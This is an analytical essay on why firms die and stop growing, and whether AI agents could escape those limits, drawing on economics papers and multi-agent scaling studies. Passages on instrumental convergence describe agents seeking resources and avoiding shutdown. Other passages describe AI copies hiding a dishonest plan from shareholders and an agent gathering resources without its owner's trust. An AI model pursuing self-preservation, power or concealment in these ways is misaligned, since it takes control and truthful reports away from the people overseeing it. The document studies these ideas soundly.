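Very old companies are a problem for the theory. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if 100 million companies all had a hazard of 0.1 per year, about 4,500 would survive for a century and none would survive for two. Yet quite a few companies in Japan and Europe are hundreds of years old. The oldest, Kongo Gumi, was founded in 578 and lasted until 2006. Part of the discrepancy comes from the hazard they chose. At 0.058, their estimate that includes companies still alive, about 300,000 would reach 100 years and about 900 would reach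 200. Even at that rate, a company as old as Kongo Gumi would be practically impossible, so some firms must face a much lower risk than others.

Reeves and Pueschel, in *Die Another Day*, a Boston Consulting Group report, dispute that the death rate is stable. They studied about 35,000 companies listed in the United States and found that the risk of disappearing within five years had risen from 5 percent to 32 percent in half a century. A constant annual hazard of 0.058 implies a five-year risk of 25 percent. They suggest that Daepp and colleagues missed the change by pooling all the decades. Both findings can be true, because the risk could be the same for young and old companies in any given year and still rise from one decade to the next.

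I doubt the rise was so large. Reeves and Pueschel mention that Compustat recorded no exits in its first 15 years. Daepp and colleagues found very few before 1975 and blamed the database, which seems to have left out many companies that had already failed. The 5 percent figure for the 1960s is probably too low. New businesses don't show the same trend. According to *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022), start-ups from 1947 to 1954 disappeared faster than those founded since 1994.

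### Most listed companies disappear without failing

Daepp and colleagues also recorded why companies left the database.

| Cause of death | Share of deaths |
| --- | --- |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| No longer listed | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Taken private | 2.8% |
| Remaining causes | 1.2% |

Bankruptcy and liquidation together account for only 8 percent of deaths. If nothing else ended companies, about 0.5 percent would die each year and their half-life would be about 150 years. That half-life is too long, because the "other" and "no longer listed" groups must include some failures. If every company in those two groups had failed, the half-life would be about 23 years. Some takeovers also rescue companies that would otherwise have gone bankrupt.

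When one company buys another, the database records a death, but the factories, staff and customers usually carry on under a new owner. The computer maker Compaq, founded in 1982, bought its much older rival DEC in 1998, and Hewlett-Packard later bought Compaq. After those two deaths, one company held the businesses of all three. A high death rate from mergers can therefore make the surviving firms larger rather than keep firms small.

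Daepp and colleagues found that a company's risk of being taken over, like its risk of dying in other ways, hardly depends on its age. Drawing on Coase's theory, they argue that if firms have already settled their boundaries sensibly, a merger should on average bring as many costs as benefits, so mergers make no more sense at one age than at another. This is only one possible explanation, and the lifespan data don't include the costs or benefits of any merger.

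### New businesses

Official statistics cover ordinary businesses as well as listed ones, and they show that age clearly matters for survival. The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics followed private-sector establishments that opened in 2013. The last row of the table uses the Bureau's figures for an older group, published in *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open*.

| Year of life | Still open at the end of the year | Closed during the year, as a share of those open at the start |
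| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 79.6% | 20% |
| 2nd | 68.9% | 13% |
| 3rd | 61.4% | 11% |
| 5th | 50.6% | 8% |
| 10th | 34.7% | 8% |
| 23rd (opened in 1994) | 18.0% | 4% |

About 13 percent of businesses last for three decades, according to Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*.

Newer groups have survived about as well so far. Axios' *Pennsylvania ranks among top states for new business survival* (2025) gives a national five-year survival rate of 51.6 percent for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019. WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026), whose figures run two years later, reports that Florida's rate fell from 49.4 percent to 45.2 percent between one year's group and the next.

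These figures probably understate how many businesses close very early, because the data include only those that survive until their first March (Utah Department of Workforce Services, *Establishment Turnover in Utah*, 2025). Knaup's *Characteristics of Survival* used quarterly data on businesses that opened in 1998 and found that 13 percent had closed within six months.

The statistics also count establishments, which are usually single shops, offices or factories, rather than firms. When a chain closes one of its thousand branches, that counts as a death even if the firm is thriving. The survival rate of new firms may therefore differ from that of new establishments.

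British figures count businesses rather than sites. The Office for National Statistics reports that 280,000 businesses closed in 2024, or 9.8 percent of those active. If that rate applied at every age, half of new businesses would close in a little under seven years. In 2025 the number of closures fell to 271,000, and Business Quarter describes that year's closure rate as the lowest since 2006.

Most owners who close a business apparently do so while they can still pay their debts. EconoTimes' *UK Data Show Firms With 20 to 49 Employees Had the Highest Insolvency Rate* (2026) puts the insolvency rate at 116 per 10,000 businesses, about an eighth of the closure rate.

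### Is it more dangerous to be young or old?

Daepp and colleagues review several proposed patterns in how a firm's risk of dying changes with age. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe suggested that new organisations die more often, a "liability of newness", because their staff are still learning their jobs and they have few established relationships with customers and suppliers. Brüderl and Schüssler instead found a "liability of adolescence" among West German businesses. The risk is low while a new firm can live on its starting capital, rises as the money runs out, and then declines. Others expect the risk to increase in old age, either because firms accumulate rules that make them rigid (senescence) or because they become very good at something customers no longer want (obsolescence).

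In 1982, the economist Boyan Jovanovic offered an explanation that fits both newness and adolescence. In his model, owners don't know at first how efficient their firms are. They learn from their profits, which also depend on luck. They expand if they find that their firms are efficient and give up if they find otherwise.

For example, suppose that half of all new firms are good and make a profit in 70 percent of years, while the other half are bad and make a profit in only 30 percent. An owner closes her firm once the chance that it is good falls below 20 percent. That chance starts at 50 percent and falls to 30 percent after one loss, so nobody closes after the first year. Two losses in a row lower it to 16 percent, and 29 percent of firms close at the end of the second year. Of the firms still open, 17 percent close in years three and four, 11 percent of the rest close in years five and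 six, and 7 percent of the rest close in years seven and eight. By then 86 percent of the surviving firms are good.

The hazard falls with age in this example because the bad firms exit, even though no firm improves. Selection might also explain why listed companies have such a flat hazard, since most have been through years of it before they sell shares to the public. The money they raise from the sale could explain their low death rate in the first few years after listing.

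Four percent of the American establishments that opened in 1994 closed in their 23rd year. If firms closed only because their owners learned they weren't good enough, closures would be very rare by that age, because the owners would have had plenty of time to find out. Hugo Hopenhayn's 1992 model explains these closures better. In the model, a firm's productivity keeps changing at random, and the firm closes when its productivity falls too low to cover the fixed costs of staying open. A firm far above that level is safe for now, but a run of bad luck can still force it to close. New firms keep replacing those that close, so an industry can stay the same size while the firms in it change. Hopenhayn also found that fewer firms close when starting one is more expensive, because weak firms face less competition from newcomers.

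Hopenhayn's model assumes that shocks hit each firm independently, but in reality one shock can hit many firms at once. Of the mining, oil and gas establishments that opened in 2013 and were still open in March 2015, 23 percent closed within a year, after a collapse in oil prices. That is about twice the share expected from the usual decline in closure rates as establishments age.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who studied organisations much as ecologists study species, argued that firms find it hard to adapt to such changes. In their account, customers and investors favour organisations that do the same thing reliably year after year. A firm needs fixed routines to be reliable, and those routines make it slow to change. If it reorganises, it loses some of its reliability and becomes almost as vulnerable as a new firm. Old firms should therefore be safe until their surroundings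 change. Reeves and Pueschel give a similar account of DEC and other large computer makers, which they think often reacted too slowly to newcomers such as Compaq.

The American figures clearly support a liability of newness, with risk falling as firms age, at least for the first few decades. British insolvencies look more like a liability of adolescence, where risk starts low and peaks later, with a rate of only 37 per 10,000 among businesses under two years old. Both patterns can hold if most owners who give up early do so before they run out of money. Obsolescence, where risk rises as a firm gets older, is harder to rule out. As weak firms close, the average risk falls, which could hide a rising risk for each firm that remains.

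### When growth outruns death

How much a limited lifespan restrains a firm depends on how fast the firm grows. Suppose many firms each start with $1 million of assets and grow at a steady rate g while they last, and that each faces a constant hazard λ. Counting those that have disappeared as zero, the average firm after t years has

$1 million × e^((g − λ)t)

If λ is 0.058, as for listed companies, only 5.5 percent of the firms survive for 50 years.

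| Growth per year | Assets of a survivor after 50 years | Average over all the firms that started |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | $7.4 million | $0.4 million |
| 5.8% | $18 million | $1 million |
| 10% | $148 million | $8.2 million |

The average rises only if growth exceeds the hazard. The assets a firm has on average when it dies are

$1 million × λ / (λ − g)

which is $3.2 million for a growth rate of 4 percent. As g approaches λ, this average increases without limit, because a few very old firms become enormous. Most firms still don't get far. At 10 percent growth, half of them are gone before they reach $3.3 million. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI agent, though different things might end it.

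Among real businesses, closures have mostly outpaced the survivors' growth. The American establishments that opened in March 1994 started with an average of about 7.3 workers, and those still open in 2017 had an average of 22.7. The average size of the survivors grew about 5 percent a year, partly because small establishments closed. But about 7.5 percent of establishments closed each year, so the group's total employment fell from 4.1 million to 2.3 million. The gap narrowed as the group aged. From 2009 to 2017, the survivors' average size grew 3.3 percent a year, while 4.4 percent of establishments closed each year.

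Mergers and acquisitions, in which the assets pass to another firm, account for nearly half of the 5.8 percent hazard of death for listed companies. Death therefore limits how much a single company can accumulate more than it limits how much one owner can end up with.

The formula also assumes that fast growth doesn't itself make a company more likely to die, but it may. Reeves and Pueschel found that companies whose revenue shrank fastest were the most likely to disappear, but those whose revenue grew fastest were almost as likely to. Companies with moderate growth were the safest. This held after allowing for age, size, industry and profitability. The pattern fits Penrose's picture of managers who take on too much, but the study counts takeovers as deaths, and buyers may just prefer fast-growing companies.

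### Do large firms die less often?

Larger firms generally live longer. Daepp and colleagues found that companies lasted longer if they were larger when they entered the database. Reeves and Pueschel report that small listed companies have always faced a greater risk of dying than large ones, and that small, young companies faced a risk more than 25 percent above average. Dunne and colleagues found the same for manufacturing plants. A large firm has more savings and more products to fall back on, and fewer companies can afford to buy it.

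Insolvency in Britain doesn't follow this pattern. The rate was highest for businesses with 20 to 49 employees. Those with one employee or none had a rate of 82 per 10,000, which was below the overall average. A one-person business may have too few debts to become insolvent, while one with 30 employees has to pay wages every month whether or not its customers have paid.

It is also unclear how much size itself protects a firm. In both Jovanovic's and Hopenhayn's models, good firms grow large and survive, so large firms would outlive small ones even if size gave them no protection. In that case, a merger between two weak firms would produce a larger firm that was no safer.

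If the risk does fall as a firm grows, death mainly removes small firms. Suppose a firm grows by 5 percent a year from 10 employees and faces an annual hazard of death of 8 percent until it has 100 employees, and 3 percent afterwards. Reaching 100 employees takes 46 years, and only about one such firm in 40 survives that long. After that, the firm's growth rate exceeds the hazard, so its expected size increases by about 2 percent a year.

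## The argument that AI agents would escape the limits on size

Knight's firm wants to expand because monopoly is profitable. An AI agent could have a more general reason to expand. Whether its task is to cure a disease or win at chess, money and computing power would probably help, and it can't finish either task if someone switches it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's version, a few means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

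### A reason to acquire, but not at any cost

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it, because most agents care about more than one thing. He says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that does pursue resources may also stop well short of catastrophe, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

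Thorstad also doubts that advanced AI would lack such scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But this shows only that the model could give the right answer, and an agent with money and tools might act differently.

Tarsney (2025) formalises the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and finds some truth in it. But he thinks the thesis may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

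Instrumental convergence therefore gives an AI agent a motive to grow, but firms have always had one too. To conclude that an agent would grow larger than firms do, we also need a reason to think that the limits on firms wouldn't apply to it.

### Wei Dai's argument

The computer engineer Wei Dai offered such a reason in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

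1. Many industries have large economies of scale, which push companies to grow.
2. Companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people.
3. Most of this cost comes from people who have different goals and keep information from each other.
4. Copies of one AGI would share the same goals, as would AGIs that all served the same person.
5. A company run by such AGIs could therefore grow much larger than any company today.

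Dai couldn't see why, on grounds of efficiency alone, one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

One of the economies of scale Dai had in mind comes from merging monopolies. Suppose again that buyers would take 100 units of a product if it were free and one fewer for each dollar of the price. One monopoly makes it for $20 a unit, and another is the only shop that sells it. The manufacturer earns the most by charging the shop $60, and the shop then earns the most by charging the public $80. They sell 20 units and make a combined profit of $1,200. If they merged, they would charge $60, sell 40 units and make $1,600, so the owners and the customers would both gain. A human company might lose the extra $400 to bureaucracy, but Dai expected an AGI company to keep nearly all of it.

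Shared goals would save money because agents would have no reason to mislead each other. A division head who needs 10 machines may ask for 15 because she expects head office to cut her request, and head office cuts it because it expects her to exaggerate. Two copies of an agent with the same goal could just ask each other how many machines they need. Selective intervention would also become easier. A parent company can't credibly promise to leave a manager's profits alone, but a manager who didn't care which division earned the profits wouldn't need the promise.

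A reader of Dai's post noticed that Bostrom had made many of the same points in his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom added that an AI with "perfectly loyal parts" would have no unhappy employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

### Copying the chief executive

Hadfield and Koh reach a similar view from economics. They write that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI". People communicate slowly and can't put everything they know into words, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, whereas designers might be able to build agents that never shirk.

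They expect AI to favour large firms in two ways. As agents work, they produce data that can make them better at the job, and the firm can copy each improvement to all of them. Skills learned in one industry may also be useful in others, which would let a firm spread into many markets. Hadfield and Koh cite a model of this second effect in which many specialised firms suddenly give way to a few very large ones once organising becomes cheap enough.

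In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google run by AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai can't oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers. A central version would absorb everything the copies learned. Google could also copy a whole team that worked well together, without the years of training that Penrose thought a growing firm needs. Patel gives this scenario a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

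Copying alone wouldn't answer the objection of Kaldor, who thought adding directors to a board hardly helps, since each still has to weigh every option. Thirty thousand copies of Pichai could have the same problem. Patel's case therefore depends more on the central version of Pichai, which would have to understand the whole company at once. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing power for it.

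### Is coordination what stops firms?

Dai's second premise, that companies grow to a certain size and then stop, is weaker than it looks. American workers are spread almost evenly across firms of very different sizes, and among larger firms, percentage growth depends little on size. Coordination costs could still limit firms, either by slowing every firm's growth or by giving each firm its own maximum size. But if Walmart already sells people nearly all the groceries they want from it, a perfectly loyal staff would lower its costs without making it many times larger.

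The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to the third premise when he summarised the post for his newsletter. He found the argument "quite compelling", but he doubted that differing goals were the main problem in large organisations. When he had worked in big companies, his goals had matched the company's, but its plan was too large and complicated for him to understand. Explaining such a plan could take a lot of effort even if everyone shared the same goals.

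Dai answered that a company with fully loyal workers wouldn't have to explain the whole plan. It could let each division run like a separate company, and the chief executive would step in only in the rare cases where coordination would help. Dai took this idea from the economist Robin Hanson.

Shah worried that such divisions would no longer face competition, so nobody would know which were any good. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts and the company could close any that lost money. He admitted that a division's benefit to the rest of the company might be hard to judge, as the earlier example shows. To reach the best price of $60, the factory has to supply the shop at its cost of $20. The factory's accounts then show no profit, although the company would have nothing to sell without it, so head office would have to work out the factory's value in some other way.

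By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting goals cause most of the trouble. Dai still had some doubts, mainly because Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Dai asked Hanson what else mattered and got no answer.

Economists had already proposed some of those other factors. In Garicano's model, managers run out of time even though nobody has conflicting goals, and Williamson's control loss also occurs without such conflict. But the Mumbai textile firms stayed small partly because their owners feared theft, which fits Dai's account. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a large firm's coordination cost comes from each source, so the word "most" in the third premise is a guess.

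### Do copies want the same thing?

Whether copies of an AI share a goal depends on their instructions. Suppose one copy runs the factory and another runs the shop, and the owner tells each to maximise its own division's profit. They will charge the public $80, like the two human monopolies. Being identical doesn't help, because each is trying to increase a different division's profit. If the owner tells both to maximise the company's profit, they can agree on $60.

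An owner could give every copy that second instruction, but "maximise the company's profit" isn't much help to a copy answering a customer's complaint. That copy needs a more specific target, such as settling complaints quickly, and it may then settle them too generously. Human companies have the same difficulty with sales targets. Copies that cared about the company's profit might correct for a badly chosen target, while copies trained only to do as they are told might not.

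Memory could also make copies differ. A copy that has spent a year with one customer has information that the others lack, and it may give that customer's wishes more weight. Hadfield and Koh cite recent work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. If their preferences shift with the wording of a request, two copies with different histories could have different preferences even if nobody intended it.

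Dai thought that an AGI's copies could specialise and probably still share its values. He contrasted them with digital copies of human brains, or emulations, which the researcher Carl Shulman had discussed in an earlier paper. A company of emulations would have to choose between copying the best person for each job, which would bring in many people's values, and copying one person for every job, which would make the work worse. Dai also agreed with Shah that the argument doesn't apply to a collection of separate AI services, each trained for its own task, which could have conflicts much like those between human departments.

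Even if copies share their goals, they are also likely to share their mistakes. If a checker misses one error in ten, adding a second checker whose mistakes are unrelated would let only one error in 100 through, but adding a copy that misses the same errors would still let through one in ten. Large firms depend heavily on catching errors as messages pass through them, so a company of copies might need checkers of a different kind. Hadfield and Koh have the same worry about the whole economy, where similar agents in many firms could all go wrong together.

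### A company of copies still has an owner

Copies of an AI agent that agree with each other don't necessarily agree with their owner. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing a contract, because designers can't specify in advance everything they want from the AI. They conclude that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that designers could prevent shirking, because designers who could set an agent's goals that precisely would have solved much of the alignment problem.

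Patel thinks the principal-agent problem would disappear inside an automated firm but get worse between the firm and its shareholders. The AI managers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know about as much as they do now. Human employees sometimes report a dishonest boss, but copies that shared the boss's goals would have no reason to. Bostrom also thought an AI whose parts were loyal could more easily pursue a secret plan for a long time.

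Distrust could keep such a company small, as it apparently did with the Mumbai textile firms. A cautious owner might hand over to AI agents only as much of her business as she could check. That limit depends on the owner being in charge, and an AI agent that gathered resources for itself wouldn't need her trust.

Governments could also step in. Shah expected existing institutions to stop any company from becoming too powerful, and thought the greater danger was a government that used AGI to free itself from its voters. Dai pointed out that merger law mainly forbids deals that reduce competition, and that a merger of monopolies in unrelated industries arguably doesn't reduce it. Shah guessed that courts would follow the spirit of the law.

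Dai also argued that a country that put its whole economy under one AGI would outcompete the rest, so other countries would have to copy it. But he noted that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, and he called this a warning about theoretical predictions like his own.

### Hayek's local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central planning in 1945. He held that much of the knowledge an economy relies on, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty, is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. Because no planner could collect it all in time, he argued that the people who have it should make the decisions.

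Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether this would still be true with very powerful AI. They start from Grossman and Hart's theory, in which people invest more effort when they own the assets they work with. For example, a café manager learns what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If only she can know this, she should own the café, because headquarters can't make good use of the café without her. But if software can learn the same thing from sales records, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate that café with all the others.

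Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it collects. In their model, there are N branches, and headquarters can process information from K of them. Coordination makes effort at those branches λ times as productive, and a manager on her own could achieve a share α of what she achieves together with headquarters. Central ownership is then better whenever

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

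For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, the condition gives these results.

| Cafés that headquarters can process | Central ownership is sure to be better if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

AI should increase K, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. But N appears in the formula too. If λ is 1.5 and α is 0.2, the condition holds for chains of up to about 1.25 times K branches. Doubling the capacity of headquarters doubles that number, but doesn't make it infinite. (Central ownership might still be better in larger chains, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

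The examples given for this argument come from older technology. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop firms' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third. These cases show that computers can move decisions to the centre, at least where shops all do much the same thing. They are weaker evidence about industries where every job is different.

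Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons for decisions to stay local. They note that people still read faces and handle rare cases well, but expect this advantage to shrink. Physical distance will always matter for some decisions. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals take minutes to arrive, and trading programs run close to the exchange because even milliseconds of delay matter. But one organisation could still own every rover, so local decisions don't require local ownership. Delay limits how closely a centre can direct its parts more than how many parts it can have.

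A firm that owned nearly everything would also struggle to tell which of its operations were wasteful. Hayek's predecessor Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without private owners who trade machines and factories, such goods have no real market prices. Today, a carmaker can learn that its own plant is wasteful by asking what an outside supplier charges. If it had bought all the suppliers, it would have no outside price to compare. Patel gives a similar reason why one "gigafirm" might not take over the economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal planning has to be checked against some outside measure of success, which markets provide through profit and loss. This is a good reason to doubt that one firm would own everything, but it would hardly limit a firm ten times the size of Amazon, which would still have plenty of suppliers and competitors.

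### Cheaper markets could shrink firms

AI can also make the market cheaper to use, and as Coase's footnote on the telephone implies, firms grow only if their internal costs fall by more. Klein and Wieczorek expect market costs to fall by more in some industries. Suppose 100 suppliers of software services have to work together. If each pair needs its own connection, someone has to maintain 4,950 connections. With one shared standard, 100 are enough. AI agents could translate between systems and repair connections when something changes. A company could then hire a different specialist for each task and do little of the work itself. Klein and Wieczorek call this a "headless firm".

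Someone still has to check the results, so Klein and Wieczorek's prediction holds only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of suppliers. It fails if each added supplier can disrupt the work of all the others, or if one company gains control of the shared standard. They expect firms to shrink mainly where knowledge changes fast, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. But a giant firm could spread that cost over many divisions in the same way.

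Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use almost the same arithmetic to argue for centralisation. In their version, branches need fewer connections because each deals with headquarters instead of with every other branch. A hub reduces the number of connections whether it is a head office or a public standard, so we can't predict from this arithmetic whether firms will grow or shrink.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, look at companies that sell specialised AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers used to buy a complete package from one company because combining parts from several suppliers was too much trouble, but a general AI agent can now combine them. Customers in these fields also pay for someone to take responsibility, such as a licensed accountant who signs the accounts and keeps the evidence behind them. Hydari and Muzaffar think the specialist firm should usually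 keep that part of the work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) likewise points out that a simple comparison of market and internal costs does not settle who will be responsible for the result.

Open standards don't stop large firms from gaining power either. Hydari and Muzaffar note that the company whose agent receives a customer's request can favour some specialists over others, or build its own version of what they sell. The economy could then have many small specialists that all depend on a few very large AI companies.

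Dai's argument does provide one reason why costs might fall further inside firms than between them. AI can make searching and paperwork cheaper in both cases, but two firms' agents would still serve different owners, while copies of one agent inside a firm might have no conflicting goals. This advantage may not last. Hadfield and Koh mention that AI agents could read each other's code before agreeing to a deal, which in theory can make cooperation possible between strangers who would otherwise cheat. If that worked in practice, dealing with another firm's agent might become nearly as cheap as dealing with one's own.

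Early data don't settle whether AI lets firms grow larger. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that larger Danish firms were more likely to adopt AI, but this doesn't show that AI made them large. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) warns that different measures of a firm's AI use can lead to different conclusions about AI's effects.

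### A model in which it depends on how good the AI is

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to Garicano's model of workers who pass hard problems up to a manager, whom they call a solver. With z for the share of problems that workers can solve themselves and h for the time each question takes, the solver's span of control is again

1 / [h(1 − z)]

AI agents can be either workers or solvers, but they all know the same amount. In a December 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs reported that AI makes firms smaller when it knows about as much as an ordinary worker, and larger when it knows as much as a solver.

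The numbers they use in their illustrations show why. There, h is one half, and people's knowledge is spread evenly from zero to one.

| | Problems the best workers can solve | Largest team per solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 76% | 8.5 |
| Basic AI | 42.5% | 3.5 |
| Advanced AI | 85% | 13.3 |

Basic AI takes over routine work, so the best human workers become solvers, who help other workers with problems they can't handle. The remaining workers, human or AI, need help more often, so each solver can support fewer of them. Advanced AI pushes the less knowledgeable solvers back into ordinary work, where they rarely need help, so teams grow. The same AI could be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poor one, so it might shrink firms in the rich country and enlarge them in the poor one.

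As z, the share of problems a worker can solve, approaches 1, the possible size of a team grows without limit. If an AI could solve 99.9 percent of problems, one person could supervise 2,000 copies of it, even if answering each question took half as long as doing a job.

But the model can't produce Dai's giant company. In the model, a firm never uses AI for both jobs, because a copy has nothing to learn from another copy with the same knowledge. A company without people is therefore a single AI agent working alone. The model also leaves out fixed costs and allows a firm only two layers, so copies would gain nothing by joining. Real copies could still help each other if they had different memories, or if one used much more computing power on a problem. Ide and Talamàs's result is better evidence about firms that mix people with AI than about an AI that grows on its own.

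### An AI agent isn't a firm

Dai, Patel and the economists all discuss companies, but an AI agent that acquires resources doesn't have to be one. A company has to sell something for more than it costs to produce, or its investors will eventually stop funding it. An agent needs enough income to pay for its computing power, but it can spend the rest on its goal without earning anything back. An agent that values resources only as a means still has a reason to avoid waste, because money lost on one project isn't available for the next.

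AI may not need human customers either. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If some machines reproduce faster than the rest and buyers can't reliably tell them apart, the fast ones take over. Eventually all production goes into making machines, and people consume nothing. This is an extreme result from a simple model, but it shows that AI could keep expanding without human buyers.

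An agent also would not have to employ anyone. It could rent computers, hire contractors and buy anything else it needed, so it could control a fortune and still be tiny by number of employees, the usual measure of firm size. For now, a person or a company would have to hold the property for it. Hadfield and Koh note that the law has no system for registering AI agents, though it could one day let them own assets and be sued in their own name.

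Owning things is also much easier than running them. An investment fund with a small staff can own shares in thousands of companies because it leaves the management to others. An agent whose only goal was wealth could do the same, and the limits on coordination would not apply to it. But if its goal required new factories or a large research programme, it would have to direct a lot of work itself, and its copies would have to coordinate better than people do.

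## Coordination costs measured in teams of AI agents

If Dai is right, coordination costs should be far lower among copies of one AI than among people. Researchers have begun to measure these costs in today's agents by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. Many of the teams are copies of a single language model with a common goal, which is close to the case Dai had in mind, although the models are much less capable than the AGI he wrote about.

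*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In some teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In others, the agents debated as equals, or combined debate with a coordinator. In the rest, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without checking them.

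| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, compared with a single agent | Worst team, compared with a single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Teams did best where agents could work on different parts of a task at the same time. For a financial question, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already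 see, so only the third did anything necessary. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks in a set. If a single agent already succeeds 80 percent of the time, a team can gain at most 20 points, but it still has to spend tokens on coordination. The threshold isn't exact, since the best team improved on single agents at office tasks even though a single agent already solved 63 percent of them. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. Better models could still need teams, because their owners can give them harder tasks.

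Kim and colleagues also estimated that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work the errors caused, based on records of what the agents wrote, not how many more answers were wrong. The separate agents failed 63 percent of tasks, compared with 54 percent for teams with a coordinator and 53 percent for single agents. Checking helps, as it does against control loss in human hierarchies, but by much less than the amplification estimates suggest.

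The fixed budget explains part of the teams' trouble. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, and a team with a coordinator took about 28. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens, that leaves about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. For n agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For ten agents, this predicts 157 turns of about 30 tokens each, or a sentence or two. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens for reasoning. But this limit holds for a fixed token budget, and an owner who expects a larger team to earn more can buy more tokens. In a side test with up to nine agents, one model did best with seven.

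### Cost per agent and cost per job

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of the same model on exam questions. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the team's answer. Teams of small models only got worse as they grew. With larger models, accuracy often rose at first and then fell.

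Long conversations can confuse a language model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that made every conversation equally long. Accuracy still rose and then fell as teams grew. One model got 61 percent of abstract algebra questions right with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. The test asked 17 questions three times each, so these scores represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, and chance could explain differences that small. The result is more convincing because a similar pattern appeared in other subjects and in a second set-up where the agents debated more freely. In one philosophy discussion, teams of four or five agents wasted part of their time on apologies and praise, much as people do in meetings.

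The number of tokens grew roughly with the square of the number of agents, because everyone had to read everything. In three rounds, n agents write 3n messages, and the author of each message first reads all the earlier ones. The agents therefore read a total of

3n(3n − 1)/2

messages. That makes 15 for two agents and 276 for eight, so four times as many agents do 18 times as much reading.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications such as an online shop. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest. Suppose one agent needs 100,000 tokens to build a shop, while eight agents use 60,000 each. Tokens per agent have fallen by 40 percent, but the shop now takes 480,000 tokens. A larger team makes sense only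 if it builds a better shop or finishes sooner, and the comparison of team sizes measured neither.

### Why teams need so many messages

A single agent keeps what it has read and done in one context, the text a model can take into account at once. When several agents share a job, each has only part of the information and has to summarize what the others need in messages. A more detailed message leaves out less but takes up more of the receiving agent's context, leaving less room for its own work.

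The number of possible links also grows faster than the team. Among n agents there are

n(n − 1)/2

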